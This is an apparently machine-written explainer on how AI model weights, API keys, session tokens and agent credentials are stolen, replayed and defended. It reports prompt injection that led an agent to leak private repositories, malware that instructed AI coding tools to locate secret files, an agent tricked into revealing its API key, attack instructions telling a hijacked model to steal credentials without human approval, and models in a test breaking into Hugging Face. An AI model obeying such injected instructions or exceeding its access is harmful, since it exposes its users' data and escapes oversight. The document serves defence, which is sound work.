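# Protecting AI model weights and API credentials against replay and duplication

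## What can be copied, and what it means to replay it

Protecting an AI system against copying means protecting two kinds of data, the model's weights and the credentials that control access to the model and the systems around it. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and most of what the developer spent to build the model went into producing them. Credentials are the strings and cryptographic keys that people, programs and AI agents use to identify themselves to a computer. Both are ordinary data, so a copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the copying because the original stays in place. An owner who does notice can usually cancel a stolen credential, but has no similar remedy for stolen weights.

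### Keys, tokens and weights

An API key is a long string that a program sends with each request to an online service's application programming interface (API). A thief with a copy can send requests that the service treats as the customer's, run up the customer's bill and access any data the key gives access to. The customer can delete the key, which disables every copy, including those in the customer's own programs.

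Tokens usually don't last as long. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token to send with each later request in place of the password. Programs use an equivalent called an access token under OAuth, a standard that lets one program get limited permission to use data held elsewhere. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample reply in which the access token lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, a second secret that the program exchanges for new access tokens. A copied session or access token works until it expires or the service revokes it. A copied refresh token is more useful to a thief because it can renew that access until someone revokes it, unless the service has tied it to one program.

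An AI agent, a program in which a model acts through software tools, carries the same kinds of credentials, or a short-lived certificate that its hosting system issues to one running process. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that operators can revoke, rotate or share the credentials they give an agent. They cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities. A thief who steals a shared key can do anything it allows those agents to do, and the owner can't cancel it without stopping all of them.

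A private key is one half of a pair. Its holder uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private key. A thief who copies the private key can log in as the owner to any service that has the public key on file. Each service can block the thief by no longer accepting that public key. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires organisations that follow its identity guidelines to provide a way of invalidating a user's login device as soon as the user reports it lost, stolen or compromised. Some private keys decrypt data, and cancelling one of these doesn't stop a thief from reading encrypted files they have already collected.

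Some processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. To show outsiders that the region is genuine, the processor uses a private key, called an attestation key, to sign a statement of what the hardware is and what software the region runs. This signed statement is a remote attestation. A thief with a copy of the key can forge one on any computer, which might persuade a developer to send model weights to a machine that does not protect them. The machine's owner cannot cancel a stolen key alone, because everyone who checks attestations has to stop trusting it, and they generally depend on the manufacturer to tell them which keys to reject.

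The weights are the largest item. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, says frontier models take up terabytes of storage and cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the files avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorise it and a thief might also infer it from how the weights are laid out.

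### Replay, duplication and relay

Replay means presenting a captured secret or message again so that a service mistakes the presenter for its rightful holder. NIST's *Glossary* defines a replay attack in terms of messages captured between a user and a service, but a string found in a file or a prompt can be replayed too. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent widely used AI services roughly two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and decoy credentials for Amazon's cloud. Third parties then used the credentials, according to the newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026) in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Unlike a real key, a decoy of this sort is built to raise an alarm when someone tries it.

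Duplication means making a second working copy of a secret or of model weights while the original stays in place. NIST lists it as a separate threat from the theft of a physical device. Its examples include copying a password file or a private key held in software. Someone who copies a key file from a developer's laptop can later log in with it from another country, even if the laptop is switched off.

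In a relay, an attacker passes a live challenge to the genuine device and returns the device's answer as their own. Suppose a bank asks its customer for a six-digit code from a phone app. The attacker opens the bank's login page and shows the customer an imitation of it. The customer types in the current code, and the attacker enters it on the real page. NIST requires services to accept each code only once, which defeats replay but not this attack, because the attacker is the first to use the code. The attacker never obtains the secret inside the phone, so they must deceive the customer again for the next login, whereas an attacker who had duplicated the secret would need nothing more from the customer.

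### Bearer secrets and proof of possession

An API key or session token is a bearer secret, which means it works for whoever presents it. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token the same way and add that its user need not prove possession of any cryptographic key. The caller sends the secret in one message and the service compares it with its records, so anyone who sees the message can repeat it. Adding a serial number to the request does not help, because anyone who has recorded the request also has the serial number. The secret and the serial number are both static identifiers, values that stay the same from one use to the next.

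In proof of possession, the service sends the caller a nonce, a value it will use only once. The caller computes an answer from the nonce with a private key, typically by signing it, and sends the answer back. The service checks the signature with the public key, which it already has. The caller never sends the private key, and a recorded answer won't work the next time because the nonce will be different.

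The nonce matters as much as the signature. NIST points out that a digital signature alone does not protect against replay, because an attacker can record a signed login request that contains nothing fresh and send it again. NIST calls for nonces of at least 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion values. If the service picks them at random, an eavesdropper who has stored a million old answers has roughly a 1 in 18 trillion chance that one of them fits the next challenge.

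Proof of possession keeps the secret on the caller's machine instead of sending it in the message. A thief who copies the private key can still answer every new challenge correctly. The protection that proof of possession adds therefore depends on where the key is kept and how far into the machine an attacker can get.

### Four levels of attacker

A level 1 attacker captures a message. The 2025 guidance on OAuth security from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, gives examples of such attackers: an internet service provider, an attacker on public Wi-Fi, or a state-sponsored group with access to an internet exchange point. Encryption in transit keeps them from reading most traffic, but messages also leak at either end. Jones and Hardt warn that a token placed in a web address is highly likely to be logged. An intruder in the receiving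 service can also read tokens as they arrive.

At level 2, the attacker reads files or memory once and then loses access. A stolen backup or a software flaw that exposes part of a server's memory is enough. Files that hold keys are small, so the attacker can copy them whole. Weights are also stored in files, but the attacker has to copy terabytes in a single read.

A level 3 attacker runs code on the machine and can act there for as long as the code goes undetected. NIST's threat list describes malicious software on a victim's computer that lets remote attackers log in using a connected security device. The software doesn't need to copy the key because it can relay challenges to the device.

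At level 4 the attacker controls the machine's firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system, or has physical access to the hardware. A dishonest data-centre technician is one example. NIST lists cases in which attackers recover a key by measuring a device's power consumption or response time.

These levels distinguish an ordinary private key from a non-exportable one, which the hardware uses on request but is designed never to reveal. NIST calls a key non-exportable only if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it where the host's software can't reach it. If every component works as intended, each attacker gets the following.

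| Attacker | Bearer secret | Private key in an ordinary file | Non-exportable key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: captures a message | A working copy | One used answer | One used answer |
| Level 2: reads files or memory once | A working copy | A working copy | No copy of the key |
| Level 3: runs code on the machine | A working copy | A working copy | Use of the key while access lasts |
| Level 4: controls firmware or hardware | A working copy | A working copy | Use of the key, and perhaps a copy |

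The protection in the last column is weaker than it looks because many services issue a session token after a login with a non-exportable key. That token is a bearer secret held in the machine's memory, so a level 2 attacker who cannot copy the key may still steal the token and use it for an hour or a day. NIST cautions that hijacking a session after login can have effects similar to attacking the login itself.

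### What the owner can take back

A stolen credential is useful only while some service accepts it, and the service can refuse it on any request. Jones and Hardt specify that a server should reply with an error when it receives an expired or revoked token, so the thief's copy no longer gives access.

Cancelling a stolen key depends on somebody noticing the theft, which is easy to miss because the owner still has the key after it is copied. Cancelling it also does not recover documents the thief has already downloaded or reverse payments an agent has already made.

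A developer cannot refuse requests to a stolen copy of its model, because its monitoring, usage limits and account bans run on its own servers and the thief runs the model elsewhere. RAND judges that abuse without restrictions or monitoring is entirely feasible in this situation, and the running costs are not a major obstacle. It estimates them at under $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. At that rate, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are rough and date from 2024, but a large error in either would still leave a wide gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

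Openly published models show what anyone holding the weights can do. Microsoft and NVIDIA, in a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the original developer "cannot control every copy or subsequent modification." A thief with the weights could do the same, although the paper's advice is meant for lawful users. The weights also do not show which copy is authorised. Otsuka and colleagues note that two deployments of the same weights share one model-level identity, and that nobody can enforce uniqueness without tying a copy to particular hardware.

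RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

The size of model weights makes them easier to defend. An API key fits on a single line and can be sent in a chat message, whereas terabytes of weights take time to move, which RAND notes makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The protection has to work before the copy is complete, so RAND's study concentrates on how attackers gain access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports that it identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and defines five security levels.

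One of those ways in is a stolen credential. An engineer's access token may give read access to the store that holds the weights. The owner can revoke that token like any other, which prevents further downloads but does not affect any copy the thief has already downloaded.

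## How API keys, session tokens and agent credentials are stolen and reused

An engineer's access token is usually stored on their computer, in a settings file or in the web browser's stored data. Thieves seldom have to target a particular engineer. Many infect thousands of machines, copy every credential they find and pick out the valuable ones later. Others search published code for keys that developers left there by mistake, plant malicious code in software that developers install, or look for AI servers that accept requests from anyone.

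### Infostealers and the dump of August 2026

An infostealer is malicious software that copies passwords, session tokens and other login data from a computer and sends them to its operator. Since late 2025, Microsoft has tracked campaigns that trick Mac users with fake prompts and installers, then steal secrets from browsers, the Mac's password store and developers' tools. Session tokens are especially useful to thieves because they also bypass any second login code. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* links the growing interest in tokens to stronger logins, which have made stolen passwords harder to reuse.

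Operators sell the data in bundles called logs, with one folder for each infected machine. Vendors give some logs away to attract subscribers. Okta, a company that sells login and identity products, studied a free batch that appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. It held 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 machines, including one whose user had downloaded a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. Okta searched the folders for the session tokens of companies that offer AI services and counted how many had not expired by the release date. The largest groups were these:

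| Provider | Distinct session tokens | Unexpired on 2 August 2026 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens, but this depends on counting every Google token. Google uses one login for all its services, so a stolen Google token may open a mailbox as well as the Gemini models, and finding one does not show that the victim used AI. The Microsoft and Amazon tokens also cover services other than AI. Anthropic tokens were on about 7% of the machines.

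"Unexpired" means only that the token's expiry date had not passed. Okta did not replay the tokens, so it is unknown how many would have let a thief in. A service may already have cancelled a token because the user logged out or changed a password. Okta adds that some organisations watch for such dumps and lock affected accounts, while others accept connections only from known network addresses. The count of 164 unexpired Anthropic tokens is therefore best treated as the maximum a thief could have replayed that day. The maximum was probably higher for anyone who had the data before its free release, because fewer tokens would have expired.

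OpenAI is missing from the table because Okta counted most of its tokens separately. A search for encrypted login tokens found 2,937, most of them from OpenAI. Encryption stops a thief from reading a token's contents, but the thief can still present the whole token to the service, which decrypts it as usual.

The dump also contained 24 API keys that Okta lists as still valid, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Okta found them with TruffleHog, an open-source scanner that can check a key with the service that issued it, so its results are better evidence of usable access than an expiry date. Twenty-four is a small number for 5,871 machines, although most computer owners have no reason to keep an AI key. Okta's article recommends an Okta product that detects stolen sessions, so the company has a commercial reason to stress their danger. The article's counts are more useful than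 its conclusion because they show how much of the total comes from Google.

Infostealers also collect the files in which AI agents keep their credentials. *Infostealers Target OpenClaw AI Configuration Files* (Underhill, 2026) describes an infection, found by the security company Hudson Rock, in which the thief took authentication tokens and cryptographic keys belonging to OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. Such a file can give the thief access to every service the agent uses. The security company Gen Digital cautions that stealing the file doesn't guarantee lasting access, because some connections use short-lived credentials or keep their secrets in storage protected by the operating system.

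### Keys in published code

Many developers publish their own keys. They write a key into a program so that it can reach a service, then upload the program to GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such keys, scans the public changes on GitHub each year. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public code changes grew by 43% over the same period, so leaks rose because developers published more, not because the average change became riskier. Leaks of AI-service credentials grew faster than public code changes, rising 81% to 1,275,105.

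AI coding tools account for a small part of all leaked secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of the changes developers made with Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025, about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole, though the gap had closed by December.

A newer source of leaks is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data. Each tool sits behind a small program called an MCP server, which passes requests and results between the model and the tool. The server often needs a credential, such as a database password. Developers list their MCP servers in a configuration file, and GitGuardian found that popular setup guides recommend putting the credential in the same file. The credential is then exposed if the developer publishes the project with that file in it.

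GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it found them. More may have worked, because GitGuardian cannot automatically test many types of secret. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or similar tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. An attacker may also obtain a key kept in an ordinary file by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page for an agent to follow.

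How long a leaked key stays useful varies widely. GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It attributes this to the difficulty of replacing a key that several programs share. Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, extracted 647 AI keys from apps and other files uploaded to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but only three (about 0.5%) worked, all of them for Gemini.

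The two results are compatible. GitGuardian's 64% covers services of every kind and includes only credentials that worked when it first found them, whereas many of Fishbein's keys may have stopped working long before the test. Fishbein also suspects that AI companies search VirusTotal for their own keys and cancel them automatically. If so, how long a leaked key keeps working depends heavily on whether its issuer searches the place where it leaked.

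### Poisoned software packages

Developers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code downloaded from public registries. Packages from npm, the largest registry for JavaScript, can run code on a developer's machine during installation. An attacker who controls a popular package can therefore read files on the machines where it is installed.

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool with millions of weekly downloads. They had stolen the project's npm publishing token by exploiting a flaw in its automated GitHub processes, according to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack. They kept publishing malicious packages for four hours. The malware searched each machine for GitHub tokens, npm tokens, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then used the victim's own GitHub login to post the stolen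 data in a new public repository, where anyone could download it.

GitGuardian (2025) recovered 2,349 distinct credentials from 1,079 of these repositories and found that about half still worked. It treats each repository as one compromised machine, which is roughly right, although some victims ran the malware more than once and ended up with several repositories. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, gives a larger total of more than 1,700 users whose secrets became public. GitGuardian counted only repositories with leaks from about fifteen hours of 27 August.

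The malware also looked for AI tools on the victim's machine, including Claude and Gemini, and told them to find and list files that might hold secrets. GitGuardian found that the tools produced the list on only 95 of the 366 machines where the malware tried this, partly because some of them refused. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files that the attackers obtained this way, so the conventional part of the malware did most of the damage.

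Two days after the first theft, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, and Wiz counted more than 6,700. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in the exposed code, of which 11,168 worked. Developers tend to be less careful with code they expect to keep private. In GitGuardian's 2026 figures, 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones.

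GitHub removed the first set of repositories quickly, but this did not revoke the credentials inside them. Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours after the removal, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of 29 August. GitHub then revoked the tokens in bulk, and the share fell to about 5%. More than 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its analysis. Wiz contacted more than 50 large affected organisations, and most said they had not known about the theft.

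The following month, a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud automated the cycle of theft and reuse. After infecting a developer's machine, it looked for GitHub tokens and keys to the large cloud services. It also logged in to npm as the developer, added its own code to other packages and published them, so that it could steal and use the logins of developers who installed them. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, counts over 500 compromised packages. An npm token that worked only from the developer's own machine would have been useless on the attackers' servers, but less of an obstacle to the worm, which was already running on that machine.

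A second wave followed in November 2025. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen in it from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of them still valid. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files and tool caches, so a developer who deletes a key from one file has probably left other copies behind. Most of the machines (59%) were automated servers that test and build software, which often hold credentials for a whole team.

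### Gateways that use the key for anyone

A company that uses models from several AI providers may run a gateway, a server that attaches the right API key to each request from the company's programs and forwards it to the provider. If the gateway doesn't check who is calling, a stranger who finds its address can use the company's keys without seeing them. Replacing a key doesn't help, because the gateway will attach the new one to the stranger's next request.

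Fishbein scanned roughly 4,500 servers running eleven kinds of AI software and found open servers for every kind. Among servers running LocalAI, a program for hosting models on one's own hardware, 55% were open. About 24% forwarded requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google with working keys. Without sending a prompt, Fishbein confirmed that other gateways held working keys by requesting each one's list of models, which the gateway could return only if the provider accepted its key.

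Strangers quickly find AI servers exposed to the internet. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes an experiment in which a researcher put a decoy AI server online. Shodan, a search engine for connected machines, listed it within three hours, and the first requests that seemed to probe its capabilities came an hour later.

### The resale market

Some thieves sell the access they have stolen. Google's threat researchers have found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, so a ban interrupts the customer's access only briefly, and the provider has to find and block the next account too.

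One group of thieves appears to have used the same plug-ins to steal API keys and sell them. From October 2025 to June 2026, the group published plug-ins for JetBrains programming tools that offered AI chat and code review. The plug-ins worked as promised, but they also sent the user's API key to the group's server. Users who paid a small fee received a working key. Hackread's *15 Malicious JetBrains Plugins Caught Stealing DeepSeek, OpenAI API Keys* covers research by the security company Aikido, which thinks these keys may have belonged to other users.

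Sellers can also offer access without stolen keys. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a criminal group that hijacked exposed AI servers and sold access to them through a marketplace. Cohen and Fogel's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, from this group and others. Fishbein describes the product as a subscription to a single gateway that led to other people's machines.

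Cheap access can also come from fraud against the provider, so a low price does not prove theft. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes sellers and other abusers who register accounts automatically and use up the free trials. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found others pooling the promotional credits that AI companies give to start-ups, which reach $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. One reseller, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users. Better protection of customers' keys would not stop these sellers, because they get their credentials from the provider. None of these studies measures how much of the cheap access comes from theft and how much from fraud, and Google's 97% is the largest discount it saw, not the usual one.

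### LLMjacking and other uses

LLMjacking is the theft of access to someone else's AI model. The thief may use a stolen API key, load a stolen session token into a browser or send requests through an open gateway. Okta found that criminals load stolen sessions into special browsers that can route the connection through another computer, so that it doesn't appear to come from an unexpected country. The account's owner receives the bill, which can be very large, and any abuse is recorded by the provider under the owner's account. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in LB.ua that such attacks had grown significantly during 2026. He also counts cases in which intruders install their own models on a victim's cloud servers as LLMjacking.

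The security company Symantec recorded one such attempt in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy posing as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the operators of an attack program sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out at its owner's expense. The instructions told the model to scan for new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. They told it to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

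The honeypot logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but not all of these were attempted thefts. Symantec says most were searches for models, attempts to use stolen API keys, or probes for configuration files, but the published account does not give a figure for each. The decoy in the Kaspersky experiment received over 113,000 requests in a month, and only 23% of the traffic was aimed specifically at AI systems.

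Stolen credentials can also let an intruder move from one organisation's systems into another's. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of their hacking ability used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

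## The case for static keys with limits and monitoring

A static API key stays the same until someone replaces it, so a stolen copy can keep working for years. Developers who use static keys accept that some will be stolen. They try to limit what a thief can spend or access and to detect the theft early, much as banks do with credit card fraud. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* also compares an API key to a credit card number.

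### Why developers choose static keys

A program uses a static key by adding one string to each request, which almost any tool or programming language can do. The program doesn't have to fetch a new token before the old one expires, store a refresh token between runs, or synchronize its clock with the service's. Mistakes are also easy to trace because a mistyped or deleted key fails on the first request, whereas a program that mishandles expiring tokens may pass its tests and stop working an hour later.

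Sometimes the developer has no alternative to a static key. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services people want to connect to a model don't support OAuth, so the tools ask for API keys instead.

The survey Ganesan cites, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), found that 53% of MCP servers relied on static credentials and 8.5% used OAuth. Skverer downloaded the introductory documentation of 5,205 open-source projects and had a language model classify the credentials each one described. The static credentials were API keys and personal access tokens, long-lived strings that carry one user's permissions.

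These percentages are rough. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, so the results probably describe around 3,600 servers. The sample favoured popular projects, and the language model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown". Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells tools for managing such credentials. Even if every unknown server used OAuth, the OAuth share would be 35%, well below 53%.

### Spending caps and the largest possible bill

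With a spending cap, the provider refuses further requests once a customer's charges reach a set amount. If the daily cap is C dollars and the owner takes d days to detect the theft and cancel the key, then:

loss ≤ C × d

A cap of $100 a day and a delay of ten days limit the loss to $1,000, however quickly the thief sends requests.

Okta cites three recent losses: nearly $1 million at one organisation, $600,000 in AI credits at another and a $25,000 bill sent to a software architect. The table shows how many days each theft would have had to go unnoticed to cost as much under a daily cap.

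| Reported loss | Cap of $100 a day | Cap of $1,000 a day | Cap of $10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 million | About 10,000 days | About 1,000 days | About 100 days |
| $600,000 | 6,000 days | 600 days | 60 days |
| $25,000 | 250 days | 25 days | 2.5 days |

A daily spending cap has to suit the customer, because a thief limited to $1,000 a day would need almost three years to cause the largest of these losses but less than a month to cause the architect's.

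Of the three losses Okta reports, only the $600,000 one can be compared with an account from the victim, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR (2026) reports that an attacker found an AI agent exposed to the internet, asked it for its API key and used the key for three weeks. The attacker's use averaged about $28,600 a day. A daily cap of $10,000 would have limited the total to $210,000, and a $1,000 cap would have limited it to $21,000. The lower cap might also have stopped METR's own work, because its evaluations use large numbers of tokens. METR didn't have to pay the $600,000, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the figure as the credits' commercial value.

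When stolen keys can run up charges quickly, a spending cap matters more than quick detection. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites a finding by Google's threat researchers that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Without a cap, an owner who noticed such a theft within a day would still face a six-figure bill.

The caps that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe in their documentation are monthly, which gives weaker protection than the formula suggests. A thief can spend a whole month's allowance on the first day, and a theft that continues into the next month can use up a second allowance. The three companies' caps work as follows:

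- OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes caps for a whole organisation or a single project. The customer has to turn on enforcement, and spending can slightly exceed the cap before requests start to fail.
- Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes caps for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. If the customer doesn't set one, the organisation's overall limit applies.
- Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* describes caps for each project. They take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any excess.

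Anthropic's customers can also limit the number of tokens a workspace uses per minute, which roughly caps daily use. A limit of 10,000 output tokens per minute allows 14.4 million a day. At an assumed price of $20 per million, a thief could run up at most $288 a day in output charges.

A monthly spending cap can greatly reduce a small customer's losses, even if it takes effect after a delay. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* recounts a Reddit post by a developer at a Mexican software firm that normally spent $180 a month on Gemini. After an apparent key theft, the firm was charged $82,314 for 48 hours of use, or about $286 every ten minutes. At that average rate, the firm would have owed roughly $650 with a monthly cap of $360, twice its usual spending, and a ten-minute delay.

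A cap can also let a thief cause an outage. Once the stolen use reaches the cap, the provider refuses the owner's requests too, until the owner raises the cap or a new month begins. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) warns that disrupting automated work that depends on the model could cost more than the stolen use. Customers therefore have a reason to set their caps well above normal spending, but a higher cap lets a thief spend more.

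### Narrow permissions

A key with narrow permissions gives access only to what one program needs. In *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys*, Yankulin advises Google's customers to create each key in a dedicated project and restrict it to the services it needs. Anthropic lets customers tie a key to one workspace, so a key stolen from a test system can't be used to access files in the production workspace. If each program has its own key, the owner can also cancel one key without stopping the other programs.

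Ganesan describes a 2025 case that narrower permissions could have prevented. An attacker hid instructions in a public GitHub discussion, and an agent that read them copied material from private repositories into a public one. The agent's token covered every repository its user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private material.

A key's permissions can also widen without its owner noticing. Developers had long put Google API keys in public web pages for maps and other services where the key only identified the project. If someone later enabled Gemini in the same project, an unrestricted key began to work for Gemini too. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that the company found nearly 3,000 keys with this problem.

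Google responded by phasing out standard keys. Gemini has rejected unrestricted standard keys since 19 June 2026, and Google scheduled the rejection of all standard keys for September. Google's *Using Gemini API keys* describes the replacement, called an authorization key, which works only for Gemini by default and acts under an account created for a program. This gives the owner finer control over permissions, but the new key is still a bearer secret, so a thief who copies it can resell access to Gemini even if the key works for nothing else.

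### Allowlists and imitated identifiers

With an IP allowlist, a service accepts a key or session only from internet addresses the customer has approved. Google lets customers set one for each API key. Anthropic offers allowlists to organisations on its Enterprise plan, but its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* (2026) does not make clear whether these allowlists cover API keys for its developer platform.

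An IP allowlist blocks the most common kind of reuse, in which a thief copies a key and tries it from their own computer. Faking an approved address doesn't work, because the service would send its replies to that address instead of to the thief. The thief has to send the request through a machine at an approved address. They can do this with malware on an employee's computer or through an open gateway, since the provider sees only the gateway's address. Allowlists are also hard to maintain for laptops that move between networks or cloud programs whose addresses change.

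Many services look for suspicious changes in IP address, such as a login from Paris ten minutes after one from Tokyo, rather than keeping a list of approved addresses. Okta found criminals using anti-detect browsers, which get around this check by sending the thief's traffic through a proxy, another computer that can be in the victim's city.

A device fingerprint is a set of details that a website collects about a visitor's browser, such as its version, language, time zone and screen size. The combination may be unusual enough to recognise a returning computer. But the browser itself reports most of these details, and an anti-detect browser can report false ones. Malware that steals the session can also record the details so that an attacker can imitate them.

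Serial numbers are just as easy to repeat. Google also lets customers restrict a key to a particular website or phone app, but a program that isn't a browser can claim to be calling from any website, and the identifiers of published apps are not secret. Checking several of these values makes imitation take more work, but someone who has observed them all can repeat them. The checks are therefore useful for flagging possible theft when a value doesn't match, but a match is only weak evidence that the caller is the key's owner.

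### Scanning for leaked keys

Some providers cancel leaked keys before the owner knows about the leak. GitHub (2024) announced that it would search public repositories for Anthropic keys and send any it found to the company, which deactivates them automatically and emails the owner. Google promises similar enforcement for its authorization keys. GitHub also blocks many uploads that contain recognisable secrets, which prevents some leaks.

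Static keys suit this kind of scanning because many have a recognisable format, but the scanning only finds keys in the places it covers. GitHub's arrangement with Anthropic covers public repositories, so it would miss a key in an infostealer log or one that an attacker obtained by questioning an agent, as happened at METR. Other kinds of credential aren't always cancelled quickly even when they are published on GitHub. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later.

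### Alerts on unusual use

An alert shortens d, the time to detection. Auth0 recommends that organisations first record how many requests and tokens they normally use, including regular peaks such as the end of the month, and then investigate departures from that pattern. It expects most thieves to use a key heavily because they fear losing access, but warns that slow, modest use may go unnoticed.

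Whether an alert catches theft depends heavily on the victim's usual activity. The Mexican firm's charges over two days were more than 450 times its normal monthly bill, so even a crude comparison with past spending would have flagged them. METR regularly runs evaluations that use many tokens, and its staff were used to errors about usage limits, many of them spurious. They missed three weeks of theft that would have stood out at most organisations of METR's size.

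An alert also needs someone to act on it. OpenAI's spending alerts don't stop requests, so one that arrives on a Friday night may not be acted on until Monday. Okta reports that some providers step in themselves when they detect abuse, logging affected users out and removing their payment cards. Charges may keep appearing after the owner responds. PPC Land mentions a developer whose bill grew by $200 in 20 minutes after they had deleted all their keys, though late reporting of earlier use might explain the increase.

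### Losses that a cap does not limit

C × d limits the bill but not the amount of data a thief can read. A key to an Anthropic workspace may give access to files stored there, and the thief can copy them while spending far less than the cap. Auth0 gives the example of a company that trains a model on internal documents so that employees can ask it questions. A thief with the key could learn confidential information from a few cheap questions.

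Many of the static credentials in Skverer's survey are for services where spending is a poor measure of harm. The first sample MCP servers used personal access tokens for the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab, and a username and password for Postgres, a database program. A thief who uses the Postgres password to copy a customer database may add nothing to the owner's bill. The owner can reduce the risk by limiting which records the password gives access to and by replacing it regularly, so that a stolen copy stops working sooner.

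## The case for short-lived and rotating secrets

Regularly replacing a secret limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, even if the owner never discovers the theft. Auth0 recommends this practice, known as rotation, for API keys. Developers who favour short-lived secrets go further and have programs fetch a new credential every hour or so. They argue that thieves often take days or months to use or sell what they steal, and by then a one-hour credential is worthless. The argument applies only to credentials that a service checks, because a stolen copy of a model's weights never expires.

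### One-time codes

A one-time password has the shortest useful life because it works for only one login. Lamport (1981), in *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication*, showed how to make a thousand of them from one secret. The method uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

1. The user's computer applies F to x a thousand times and gives the result, F¹⁰⁰⁰(x), to the service.
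2. At the first login, the user sends F⁹⁹⁹(x). The service applies F once more and checks that the result matches the value it stored.
3. The service stores F⁹⁹⁹(x) in place of the old value. At the next login the user sends F⁹⁹⁸(x), and so on down to x.

In Lamport's scheme, an eavesdropper who records one password would have to reverse the one-way function F to find the next. Copying the service's database doesn't help either, because it holds only the last password used. If the two sides lose count, the service can apply F repeatedly until it finds a match. Lamport later noted that the scheme became the basis of S/KEY, a login system from the US research company Bellcore.

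Most phone apps that produce login codes use the time instead of a chain. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, define the calculation in two steps:

T = ⌊(current time − T₀) / X⌋

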